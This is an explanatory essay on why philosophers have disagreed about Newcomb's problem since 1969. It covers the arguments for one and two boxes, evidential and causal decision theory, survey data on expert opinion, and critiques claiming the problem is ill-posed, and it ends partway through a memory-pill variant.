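# Why expert disagreement over Newcomb's problem has lasted fifty years

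## Newcomb's problem and the two arguments about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose given what they want and believe. A player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the player arrived, a predictor (any being or machine with an excellent record of forecasting such choices) put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows these rules and the predictor's record but not the forecast, and wants only to leave with as much money as possible.

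| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and decision theorists still disagree about what the player should do.

Published versions of the problem differ in small ways. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original. The player still knew that one held $1,000, so making that box transparent only makes the story easier to tell. To prevent a player from defeating the forecast by tossing a coin, Nozick had the predictor leave the other box empty whenever it forecast a random choice. He asked only for a very reliable predictor, not a perfect one. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's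 paradox teach us?*, he chose this wording to avoid backward causation, since some philosophers argue that a perfect predictor would require the future to cause the past.

### From Newcomb to Nozick

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. He discussed it at length with philosophers and physicists but never published it. Benford, who had worked with him, remembered that Newcomb himself would take one box, because he saw no point in fighting a "God-like being". Newcomb's friend Martin David Kruskal, a Princeton professor, told Nozick about the problem in 1963, when Nozick was finishing a doctorate there. They were at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002).

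Nozick discussed the problem in his dissertation and then in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", published in 1969 in a volume honoring the philosopher Carl Hempel. He opened the paper by doubting that he was entitled to publish the problem, since someone else had constructed it and he was not satisfied with his own attempts to solve it. He hoped that publishing it would prompt a solution, so he could stop returning to it. Many papers followed, but no agreed solution, and the Journal of Philosophy coined the word "Newcombmania" for this surge of interest. Martin Gardner introduced the problem to a general audience in his Scientific American column in 1973.

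The two principles in Nozick's title are dominance and the maximization of expected utility. Decision theorists relied on both, which lead to the same choice in ordinary problems but to different choices in Newcomb's problem.

### The argument for two boxes

Dominance is the principle that an act is better if it does better in every state of the world that the act does not influence. Applied to the boxes, the reasoning runs like this:

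1. The predictor has already acted, so the opaque box either contains $1,000,000 or is empty.
2. Nothing the player does now can change which of these is true.
3. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000.
4. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing.
5. Two-boxing therefore pays $1,000 more in either case, and the player should take both boxes.

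The argument depends mostly on step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is also wasted, so she should not study. Her reasoning has the same form as steps 3 to 5, but it is plainly bad because studying raises her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning works only when the act does not affect which state holds. Two-boxers maintain that Newcomb's problem meets this condition and the exam does not, because the predictor acts before the player chooses.

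The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a second argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend of the player has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice will pay more. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. The player can therefore work out her advice without seeing the signal, and it seems perverse to ignore what a trusted and better-informed friend would certainly recommend. A one-boxer can reply that the friend would give every player the same signal, and that players who act on it nearly always find the opaque box empty.

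### The argument for one box

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record:

1. The predictor is almost always right.
2. A player who takes one box has therefore almost certainly met a predictor that forecast one-boxing, and will almost certainly get $1,000,000.
3. A player who takes both has almost certainly met a predictor that forecast two-boxing, and will almost certainly get $1,000.
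4. The value of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by how probable it is if the player does that act.
5. One-boxing has by far the higher average, so the player should take one box.

Step 4 is the principle of expected utility as Richard Jeffrey formulated it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), four years before Nozick's paper. Earlier theories, such as that of the statistician Leonard Savage, gave each state of the world a probability that did not depend on the player's act. Jeffrey let the probability vary with the act, which handles the exam correctly because passing is likely if the student studies and unlikely if she does not.

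The choice of table matters. Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table for the same problem, with columns labeled "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken".

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this version, and one-boxing looks clearly better if the first column is very likely. Schmidtz and Wright argue that either table can mislead. The first table misleads when the player's act influences which column is the real one, as in the exam. The second misleads when act and state are correlated but the act does not influence the state.

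Nozick offered a case of that last kind. Joe does not know whether his father is Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to a taste for academic life, and Tom did not. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing athletics would give him evidence that Tom is his father and that he will escape the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father was. Two-boxers reason the same way about the million. But Nozick admitted in a footnote that the example has a flaw. Joe's preference for academic life is already about as good a sign of the gene as choosing it would be, so choosing athletics may tell him nothing new.

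### The two rules

Two general theories grew out of these arguments. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the outcome is expected to be given that the act is done. In symbols, with A for an act, S for the possible states of the world, P for the player's probabilities and u for how much the player values an outcome:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, and the sum is over all the states. The formula doesn't require an account of causation, which appeals to anyone who finds causation obscure. Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to drop the word "cause" altogether.

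Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they can be expected to cause. Robert Stalnaker suggested the central step in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. They replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the player did A:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would be the case) × u(A and S)

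In the exam case the two formulas agree, because studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. A player's choice to take one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, so P(million | one-boxing) is high. But the choice does not affect the forecast, so the counterfactual probability that the million would be there if the player took one box is just the probability that it is there. The same is true of taking both boxes.

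Lewis wrote the rule differently. His version sums over hypotheses K, each a complete account of how the things the player cares about depend causally on what the player does now:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

The change matters in games of chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that wins $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no truth about how an untossed coin would have landed, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false and have probability zero. The Gibbard and Harper formula then gives the bet a value of zero, although the bet is certain to lose money. Lewis's version avoids this error because its hypotheses can specify chances instead of definite results. The two versions of CDT agree in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box settle what each act would yield.

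Lewis objected that the evidential rule recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In his view, a person who takes only the opaque box to have good evidence about its contents has confused a sign of wealth with a means of getting it.

### The numbers for a predictor that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, and the player values money in proportion to its amount. EDT then gives:

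- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

For CDT, let m be the player's probability that the million is already in the box. The same m goes into both calculations:

- One box: m × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If m is 0.01, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If m is 0.99, they are worth $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of m, so a follower of CDT can decide without knowing m.

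The two rules conflict even when the predictor is far less accurate than this. With accuracy p, the expected value under EDT is $1,000,000 × p for one-boxing and $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 for two-boxing, so EDT favors one-boxing when p is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the sure prize divided by the value of the big one. Raising the sure prize from $1,000 to $900,000 moves the threshold to 95%, so with a 99% predictor EDT still favors giving up the sure $900,000.

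Lewis's accuracy threshold applies to the average of two probabilities: that the predictor is right given that the player takes one box, and that it is right given that the player takes both. A predictor can have a high overall success rate without being able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers. If seven people in ten take one box, a machine that predicts one-boxing for everybody is right 70% of the time. But it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average is 50%, just under the threshold. Because the machine puts the million in the box for everyone, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

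Lewis argued that because the threshold is so low, another person can take the predictor's place. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people in separate rooms may each take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines. If a player thinks the two are even slightly more likely than not to decide alike, the other person's choice serves as the prediction, and the two rules conflict exactly as they do in Newcomb's problem. Lewis took this as an answer to those who dismiss the problem as science fiction, since such dilemmas are common.

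### What the two sides agree on

One-boxers and two-boxers accept the same payoffs and the same record for the predictor. They mostly agree that the contents of the box do not change while the player deliberates, and each camp can confirm the other's arithmetic. Lewis, a two-boxer, granted in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxers have their millions while two-boxers like him have their thousands. A one-boxer can grant that a player who takes one box and finds the million could have had $1,000 more by taking both.

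The lasting split is puzzling because the two sides agree on the facts. In such a disagreement, one expects somebody to find a mistake in one of the arguments or a missing piece of information that settles the matter. Nobody has found a mistake that both sides recognize, and better information about the predictor does not seem to help. Some one-boxers think a predictor known to be infallible would end the argument, because the player would then be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal decision theorists such as Howard Sobel reply that a player who takes one box would still have done better by taking both.

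Philosophers have proposed several explanations for the disagreement. The story may be ambiguous and describe two different games, with each side correctly solving one of them. The two sides may instead mean different things by "rational", in which case the dispute is verbal and would disappear if they stopped using the word. Or two-boxers may be judging the single act of choosing, while one-boxers judge the disposition behind it, the standing tendency to choose in a certain way. Functional decision theory uses a closely related idea, treating a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor may also have modelled. The disagreement could also be about causation, and about whether a player has any control over a forecast the predictor has already made. The training and incentives of professional philosophers may keep both camps supplied with members whatever the merits of their arguments.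 There may also be no fact of the matter, so that neither answer is correct. Or philosophy may just be slow, in which case fifty years is not a long time for a question like this to stay open.

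## How opinion has divided since 1969

Before publishing the problem, Nozick tried it on friends and on students in his classes, and he reported in the 1969 paper that they divided almost evenly. Almost everyone found it "perfectly clear and obvious" what the player should do, and large numbers thought the other half was "just being silly", as Slate quotes him. The even split is notable because people were sure of their answers rather than guessing at a hard question.

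Nozick's evidence was informal. He gave no count, and he asked people he knew, who had presumably heard the problem in his own words. Later polls measured the division, but they surveyed very different groups of people, and each worded the problem differently.

### Polls of readers

Gardner's 1973 column drew a great deal of mail, which Nozick answered as a guest in the same column the next year. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favored one box, 37 favored two, and 22 took neither side, according to Scientific American (1974). One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about five to two, the same ratio that Slate gives for Gardner's mail.

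The letter writers also reasoned in very different ways. The novelist Isaac Asimov chose both boxes to assert his free will and to snub the predictor, whom he identified with God. A reader named Kalelkar challenged the first step of the argument for two boxes, that the opaque box already either holds the million or is empty. He compared the box to an electron in the double-slit experiment, where physicists cannot say that the electron went through one slit or the other. He granted that there is a strong intuition that the contents are already settled, but said that intuition had been wrong about electrons. Nozick replied with a variation in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week before the player chooses. If Kalelkar were right, this would be a significantly different problem, and it doesn't seem to be.

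The Guardian ran a much larger poll in 2016, with the sums in pounds and a predictor whose forecasts had all come true so far. *Notiser* (2017), the news notes of the Swedish philosophy journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, gives the result as 53.5% for one box and 46.5% for two. More than 30,000 people answered, according to a video transcript on VoiceTube, a site for language learners. With that many answers, chance alone would rarely move the result more than about half a percentage point from an even split, so it does not explain the seven-point lead for one-boxing. But the respondents volunteered, and nobody knows how well they represent the newspaper's readers or anyone else.

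A group can also lean heavily one way. LessWrong is an online forum devoted to better reasoning, and its members have discussed alternatives to CDT for years. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that in the forum's 2012 survey, 726 members chose one box and 78 chose two, so nine in ten of those who picked were one-boxers. Another 379 were unsure, did not understand the problem or gave no answer. Most members polled for that post put their confidence in one-boxing at 99% or more. Nozick described the same certainty, but here it comes almost entirely from one side.

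One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers in all three reader polls, by margins that ranged from slight to overwhelming. These margins are weak evidence of what people in general think, because respondents chose to take part and each group read a different version of the story. Controlled experiments are a better guide to what influences people's answers.

### Polls of professional philosophers

In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, Spencer attributes the problem's staying power partly to disagreement but mainly to the light it sheds on other questions, such as the nature of causation and what counts as an opportunity. So a steady flow of papers is weak evidence that experts are still divided. Surveys of philosophers are better evidence, and two large ones, eleven years apart, asked about Newcomb's problem.

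The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first in November 2009. They put 30 questions to faculty members at 99 departments, nearly all in the English-speaking world and Europe, and 931 people responded. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, on the website of the online index of philosophical research that hosted the survey, has these figures for Newcomb's problem:

- One box: 198 (21.3%)
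- Two boxes: 292 (31.4%)
- Other: 441 (47.4%)

"Other" was the most common answer. It covered respondents who were undecided or held another view, who skipped the question, or who did not know the problem well enough to answer. Among the 490 who took one of the two sides, 40% were one-boxers and 60% were two-boxers. Spencer compares this result with Nozick's remark and calls the divide similar.

Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with a larger and more varied group. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* puts one-boxing at 31.2%, two-boxing at 39.0% and other answers at 30.8%. The figures total slightly more than 100% because respondents could now endorse both answers, though only about one in 200 did.

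### Why the raw percentages mislead

Between 2009 and 2020, the reported share for one-boxing rose from 21.3% to 31.2%, and the share for two-boxing from 31.4% to 39.0%, mostly because the percentages have different bases. The 2009 figures are shares of everyone who took the survey. The 2020 figures leave out 714 people who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. That is 40% of all respondents, the highest figure for any of the survey's 40 main questions. Including them lowers the 2020 shares to 18.7% for one-boxing and 23.4% for two-boxing, which would suggest that both camps shrank.

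That comparison is also wrong, because the 2020 survey reached many more departments, including many where few people work on such problems. Bourget and Chalmers therefore made a separate comparison using only the 2020 respondents from 100 departments chosen by much the same criteria as the 2009 list. They counted only people who endorsed a single answer, and put those who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with it back under "other".

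| | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Other | 47.3% | 48.7% |

Opinion on Newcomb's problem barely changed between the two surveys. The 2020 column is based on 648 people, so sampling error alone could shift each figure by about three points, enough to hide a small real change but not a large one. Opinion on some other questions moved more over the same period. After adjusting for changes in how many people picked any answer at all, support for the view that the standards for knowledge claims are the same in every context fell by 7.5 points, and support for non-classical logic rose by 6.7. By the same measure, opinion on Newcomb's problem moved half a point toward two boxes. Philosophers who answered in both years also changed little as a group, which fits the general finding that individual philosophers seldom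 change their answers.

Self-selection could have distorted the result, since fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers checked by reweighting the answers to match the gender and fields of everyone invited. This lowered both camps slightly, to 17.4% of all respondents for one-boxing and 21.2% for two-boxing, because people in fields close to the problem had been more likely to respond. Among those who chose either option, the share of one-boxers barely changed, from 44% to about 45%. Reweighting cannot correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents that the organizers did not know about.

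### The specialists

In the 2020 survey, 22.7% of philosophers who listed decision theory as an area of specialization were one-boxers, compared with 46.1% of other philosophers, counting only those who chose either one box or two. Only a few topics, such as the existence of God and the nature of race, produced a larger gap between specialists and others.

So Nozick's even split describes non-specialists fairly well, including philosophers who work on other things. But people who study the problem professionally favor two boxes by a little over three to one, and they also favored two boxes in 2009. To make the polls comparable, the table below counts only people who chose one box or two.

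| Who answered | Number who picked a box | One-boxers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Letter writers, 1974 | 126 | 71% |
| LessWrong members, 2012 | 804 | 90% |
| Guardian readers, 2016 | more than 30,000 | 53.5% |
| Philosophers, 2009 | 490 | 40% |
| Philosophers, 2020, all departments | about 750 | 44% |
| Philosophers, 2020, comparable departments | about 330 | 39% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | a few dozen | 23% |

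The last row needs care because decision theory is a small field. If 45 specialists chose one box or two, a one-boxing share of 23% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 13% to 37%, though an even split is very unlikely. Respondents also chose their own specialties from a list and could name more than one, so the group may include people who have never published on Newcomb's problem.

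Majorities of this size are common in philosophy. In the same survey, 76.5% of specialists in the general philosophy of science who took a side favored scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. About 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists. An expert minority of a fifth or a quarter seems more surprising on Newcomb's problem, since the two sides agree on the facts of the case.

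An explanation of the disagreement therefore has to account for both the majority and the minority. If the arguments for the two answers were equally good, one would expect specialists to divide about evenly, or to be undecided in large numbers. A three-to-one majority for two-boxing would then be hard to explain, unless something other than the arguments produces it. But if two-boxers had a demonstration that any competent person could follow, the minority should have dwindled by now. Roughly a quarter of the specialists who take a side still reject two-boxing after reading the case for it, so anyone who thinks one-boxers are simply mistaken has to explain why experts keep making the mistake.

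The survey cannot show whether studying decision theory turns people into two-boxers or whether people already inclined to two-boxing are more likely to study it. Bourget and Chalmers decline to choose between these explanations, and they say their data do not show whether specialist opinion tracks the truth.

### Answers without reasons

The survey question, "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", left out the predictor's accuracy and the sums of money, so respondents had to remember them. The published totals also combine people who accept an answer with people who only lean toward it, so they cannot show whether philosophers are as certain as the people Nozick asked.

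The figures also don't show why people chose as they did. A one-boxer may accept EDT, FDT, or another theory that recommends one box. A two-boxer may accept CDT, may trust dominance reasoning without holding any general theory, or may suspect that the predictor can be fooled. Anyone with that last suspicion misunderstands the problem, and such people are probably rare among specialists but may be common among newspaper readers.

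An expert who favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not necessarily accept CDT. Spencer describes a case he calls Frustrating Boxes, adapted from his work with Ian Wells. A player may take an envelope containing $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. If a reliable predictor forecast that the player would take A, it put $100 in B, and if it forecast B, it put $100 in A. If it forecast the envelope, it tossed a coin to decide which box got the money. For a player who thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, CDT values each box at $50 and the envelope at $40, so it permits taking either box and forbids taking the envelope. Yet people who take a box almost always find it empty, and people who take the envelope always get $40. Spencer reports a strong intuition that the envelope is the only rational choice.

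This looks like the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for one-boxing, the argument that two-boxing cannot be rational because two-boxers predictably end up poorer. But Spencer points out that in Newcomb's problem the one-boxer typically chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and the two-boxer between nothing and $1,000. Two-boxers can therefore reply that one-boxers are richer only because they had better options. They cannot give that reply in Frustrating Boxes, where Spencer holds that all the players have equal opportunities and the envelope-takers still come out ahead. A philosopher could accept this reasoning, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still reject CDT, and would appear in the PhilPapers figures as a two-boxer.

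## The view that the problem is badly posed

Some philosophers and scientists think the disagreement has lasted because the problem is incomplete or incoherent. On this view, readers have to supply missing details, such as a probability or an account of how the predictor works, and one-boxers and two-boxers supply different ones. Each side then solves its own version correctly and concludes that the other has made a mistake. The philosopher J. L. Mackie went further and held that the situation "is of a kind that simply cannot occur". The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes this line with approval in *against newcomb*.

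Specialists sometimes use the name "Newcomb's problem" for different problems. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the 2018 essay collection, noticed that its contributors do this. José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT give different recommendations in it. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the player should regard taking one box as causing the forecast, which makes the two theories agree. Their version is therefore not a Newcomb problem by Bermúdez's definition. If this kind of confusion keeps the dispute going, stating the problem more carefully should end it.

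### Missing probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi complained in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published 1975) that the story leaves out probabilities it needs. EDT requires the probability of each forecast given each choice. Schmidtz and Wright express the predictor's accuracy this way, as the probability that it forecast one-boxing given that the player takes one box. But "the predictor is almost always right" could also refer to the probability that the player takes one box given that the predictor forecast one-boxing, which can be a different number.

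An extreme example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose players do what the predictor forecast 99% of the time, whichever choice it forecast. Suppose also that it has made forecasts for 100 million players and expected only 100 of them to take one box. Of those 100, 99 took one box and found the million. Of the other 99,999,900, 1% defied the forecast, so about a million people took one box and found it empty. Fewer than one in 10,000 one-boxers found the million. EDT therefore values one-boxing at about $99 and two-boxing at about $1,000, and recommends taking both boxes.

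Levi is right that the story has a gap, but it is easy to close by adding that the predictor predicts correctly for 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. EDT then recommends one box, CDT recommends two, and the disagreement returns. Levi's complaint can explain why people who have read loosely worded versions misunderstand each other, but it explains little of the disagreement among people who have agreed on these numbers.

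### Two games

Wolpert and Benford argue that the missing piece is a statement of who controls what, and that no figure for the predictor's accuracy can supply it. They write y for the player's choice and g for the forecast. Probability theory offers two ways of factoring the joint probability of the two:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations hold for any pair of variables, but specifying which factor the player sets and which the predictor sets turns them into different games.

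The one-boxer, whom Wolpert and Benford call Fearful, uses the first equation. The predictor sets P(g | y), and a perfect predictor sets it so that the forecast always matches the choice. The player sets P(y). Since the forecast will match her choice, she should put all the probability on taking one box, which gets her $1,000,000.

The two-boxer, whom they call Realist, uses the second equation. The predictor sets P(g), and the player sets P(y | g). She does not know the forecast, so she has to choose with the same probabilities whatever it was. Taking both boxes with probability 1 gives her the highest expected payoff for every value of P(g).

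Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose a predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and a player is equally likely to take one box or two. In Fearful's game, she then takes one box 90% of the time when the forecast was one-boxing, and 10% of the time when it was two-boxing. In Realist's game, her chance of taking one box must be 50% after either forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that the games conflict in this way for any accuracy above one half, unless the player is certain what she will do. For this reason they call the predictor's perfection "a red herring". The games still conflict if she is certain, because her choice then fixes how likely each forecast is, and Realist's game leaves that to the predictor.

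They also consider a variant in which the player first picks which game to play, and the predictor in Fearful's game is perfect. She should pick Realist's game and take both boxes only if the predictor there forecasts one-boxing with a probability above 0.999. Otherwise she should pick Fearful's game and take one box.

Realist poorly represents actual two-boxers, which weakens the argument. Realist treats choice and forecast as statistically independent, but a causal decision theorist need not. She can accept that the two are correlated, perhaps because an earlier state of her brain led to both, and still take both boxes because her choice does not affect the forecast. Gallow makes a related point: the evidential verdict depends on whether the player is predictable, while causal decision theorists recommend two boxes either way. So a two-boxer can accept every number in Fearful's table and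 reject only the claim that the player may treat the forecast as something that follows her choice. Wolpert and Benford think their solution avoids contested notions such as causality, but deciding which factor the player sets means deciding what she controls, which the two camps already disputed.

### Doubts about the stipulations

Readers can also fill in the story by disbelieving part of it. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) reports the philosopher Phyllis McKay's 2004 argument that a record as good as the predictor's would undermine the player's belief that her choice has no influence on the boxes. She might suspect clever cheating. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has similarly argued that a person inside the story could not fully believe what it stipulates. A very small doubt is enough to change what CDT recommends.

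Let e be the probability the player gives to the hypothesis that her choice really does settle what is in the opaque box, by trickery or in some other way. If it does, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, an advantage of $999,000 for one box. If it does not, two-boxing is better by $1,000. CDT then favors one-boxing when

e × $999,000 > (1 − e) × $1,000

and this holds whenever e is above 0.001. A player who sees one chance in a hundred that her choice settles the contents should expect to gain $9,000 by taking one box, by CDT's own standard.

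Doubts of this size could explain much of the one-boxing among general readers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that most participants chose one box in an earlier study, but most chose two in a later study that controlled more carefully for belief in backwards causation.

The calculation also suggests a way to tell a doubter from a convinced follower of EDT. CDT favors one box only if the player's confidence that her choice influences the opaque box's contents exceeds the sure prize divided by the big one. If the transparent box held $900,000, she would need to be more than 90% confident, whereas EDT would still favor one box if the predictor was 99% accurate. So a one-boxer who acts on a slight suspicion of influence should switch to two boxes when the sure prize rises to that amount, and a follower of EDT should not. Specialists who defend one-boxing by appeal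 to EDT are committed to not switching, so a slight suspicion cannot be their reason.

Slezak rejects McKay's approach for another reason. In his view, nobody is free to retell the story in a way that removes the puzzle, and the predictor's inexplicable success is part of the puzzle.

### The comparison with self-referential paradoxes

Slezak thinks the search for a natural explanation of the predictor's success has misled both camps. He thinks the problem has no right answer, because the player is trying to include a forecast of her decision in the reasoning that leads to it. He compares the predictor to a mirror and the problem to a Prisoner's Dilemma that the player plays against herself.

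Slezak imagines a player who resolves to choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts. The predictor forecasts whatever the player chooses, so she must choose the opposite of whatever she chooses. This has the form of the Liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Richard Jeffrey, who eventually denied that Newcomb problems are genuine decision problems, had compared them to Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs forever and returns to its starting point. Slezak wanted to make that comparison exact. If he is right, the story is a cognitive illusion, and the question experts have argued about for fifty years has no correct answer, just as no stair in the drawing is the highest.

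But Slezak's first step describes a player set on defying the forecast, and neither camp recommends that. A player who takes one box regardless of the forecast is easy to predict, so the forecast is one-boxing and the player finds the million. A player who always takes both boxes is also easy to predict, so the forecast is two-boxing and the player leaves with $1,000. Both stories are consistent, whereas the Liar sentence has no consistent truth value. The contradiction appears only for a player who hopes for a forecast of one-boxing and then takes both boxes because of that forecast.

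Slezak also weakens his case by proposing a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp would pick up the brain activity that starts about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer would fill the opaque box accordingly. If such an apparatus can work, its description contains no contradiction. Others have called the problem ill-formed for different reasons, such as the infinite regress that Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson found in its description. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) defends the problem's legitimacy against Slezak, Maitzen and Wilson.

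### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

Another argument starts from what the player knows about herself. The idea appears in Nozick's footnote about Joe's preference for academic life, and the philosopher Ellery Eells built a defence of EDT on it in the early 1980s.

In the usual illustration, a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers are more likely to have the gene, so EDT seems to recommend not smoking, although not smoking would not prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT reply that the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle". Once a person notices the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the gene, so EDT and CDT both imply that she may as well smoke.

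*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains how Eells applied this to Newcomb's problem. Something about the player must have allowed the predictor to forecast her choice, and Eells assumed that in a rational player it affects her choice through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, she learns nothing more about the forecast from her choice, so P(million | one box) equals P(million | both boxes). Two-boxing then has an expected value $1,000 higher, and EDT recommends it. If Eells was right, EDT recommends one-boxing only to a player who has not finished deliberating.

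Brian Skyrms found a gap in this defence. In his model of deliberation, the player becomes more confident that she will take both boxes while EDT values two-boxing more highly, and less confident while it values one-boxing more highly. Following Eells, he also assumed that P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) move closer together as she becomes certain of what she will do. With the usual payoffs, EDT is indifferent when the first probability exceeds the second by exactly 0.001.

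An undecided player starts with a gap much wider than 0.001, so she drifts toward one box. As she approaches certainty, the gap shrinks to 0.001 and she stops there, almost sure that she will take one box. If she became any surer, two boxes would look better and she would drift back. A player who starts out nearly certain of two-boxing does end up two-boxing, but Skyrms had shown that deliberation does not lead everyone to that choice.

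Huttegger changes one assumption by letting the two conditional probabilities move toward each other throughout deliberation, not only when the player is nearly certain of her choice. He argues that a player who finds the options equally good has no reason to stop thinking while her choice is still evidence about the forecast, since further reflection on her own attitudes may tell her more. So at the point where Skyrms's player gets stuck, the probabilities keep converging, two-boxing comes to look better to Huttegger's player, and she reverses course toward it. From almost any starting point, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes, and in one version also that the opaque box is empty.

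The result depends on what Huttegger calls integrity, which requires the player's choice to rest only on her probabilities, her values and a decision rule she accepts. If she believes the predictor knows something about how she decides that she cannot discover by reflection, some correlation between her choice and the prediction can survive, and EDT may still recommend one box. The condition is demanding because, with these prizes, reflection has to bring the probability of the million given one box to within 0.001 of its probability given both. If she finishes deliberating and thinks the million is 51% likely if she takes one box and 49% likely if she takes both, EDT still recommends one box.

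Bermúdez goes beyond Eells and argues that an ideal agent cannot face a Newcomb problem. His definition, which thiagovscoelho quotes, requires the familiar payoffs and a forecast unaffected by the choice. It also requires that the states depend probabilistically on the acts and that EDT and CDT recommend different acts.

Bermúdez adds that the conflict must be apparent to the player herself, not just to an observer. She must therefore know her own probabilities and values, and know that she maximizes expected utility. But this is the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires. Her choice is then no longer evidence about the forecast, so EDT and CDT agree.

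He also rejects the supposed real-life examples. He disputes Lewis's claim that Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems, arguing that players in a game must choose independently. If each prisoner is confident that the other reasons the same way, they are no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lewis had already answered the general argument. He granted that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent if full rationality includes complete self-knowledge. But he saw no reason to limit decision theory to such agents, since a partly rational person may be unable to tell how strong her own desires are. Huttegger replies that we should compare two theories by how each advises an agent who can fully apply it.

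*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, raises two further objections to the tickle defence. First, decision theory requires people to choose what is best given their beliefs and desires, and they can do this without knowing what their beliefs and desires are. Second, deliberation provides its information too late. While a person is still undecided about smoking, the thought that she will smoke remains bad news, and once she is certain that she will, she has already decided.

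### A version with nothing left out

The charge can be tested with a version of the story that has no gaps, and the same blog post describes one that an experimenter could nearly carry out. The player has swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill. If she took one box then, the opaque box now holds $1,000 for her favorite charity, and if she took both, it is empty. The transparent box holds $10. She has watched other people make the choice on successive days, and the experimenter correctly predicted what they would do. With these sums, Lewis's accuracy threshold is 50.5%, and the post suggests that many people in her position would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth.

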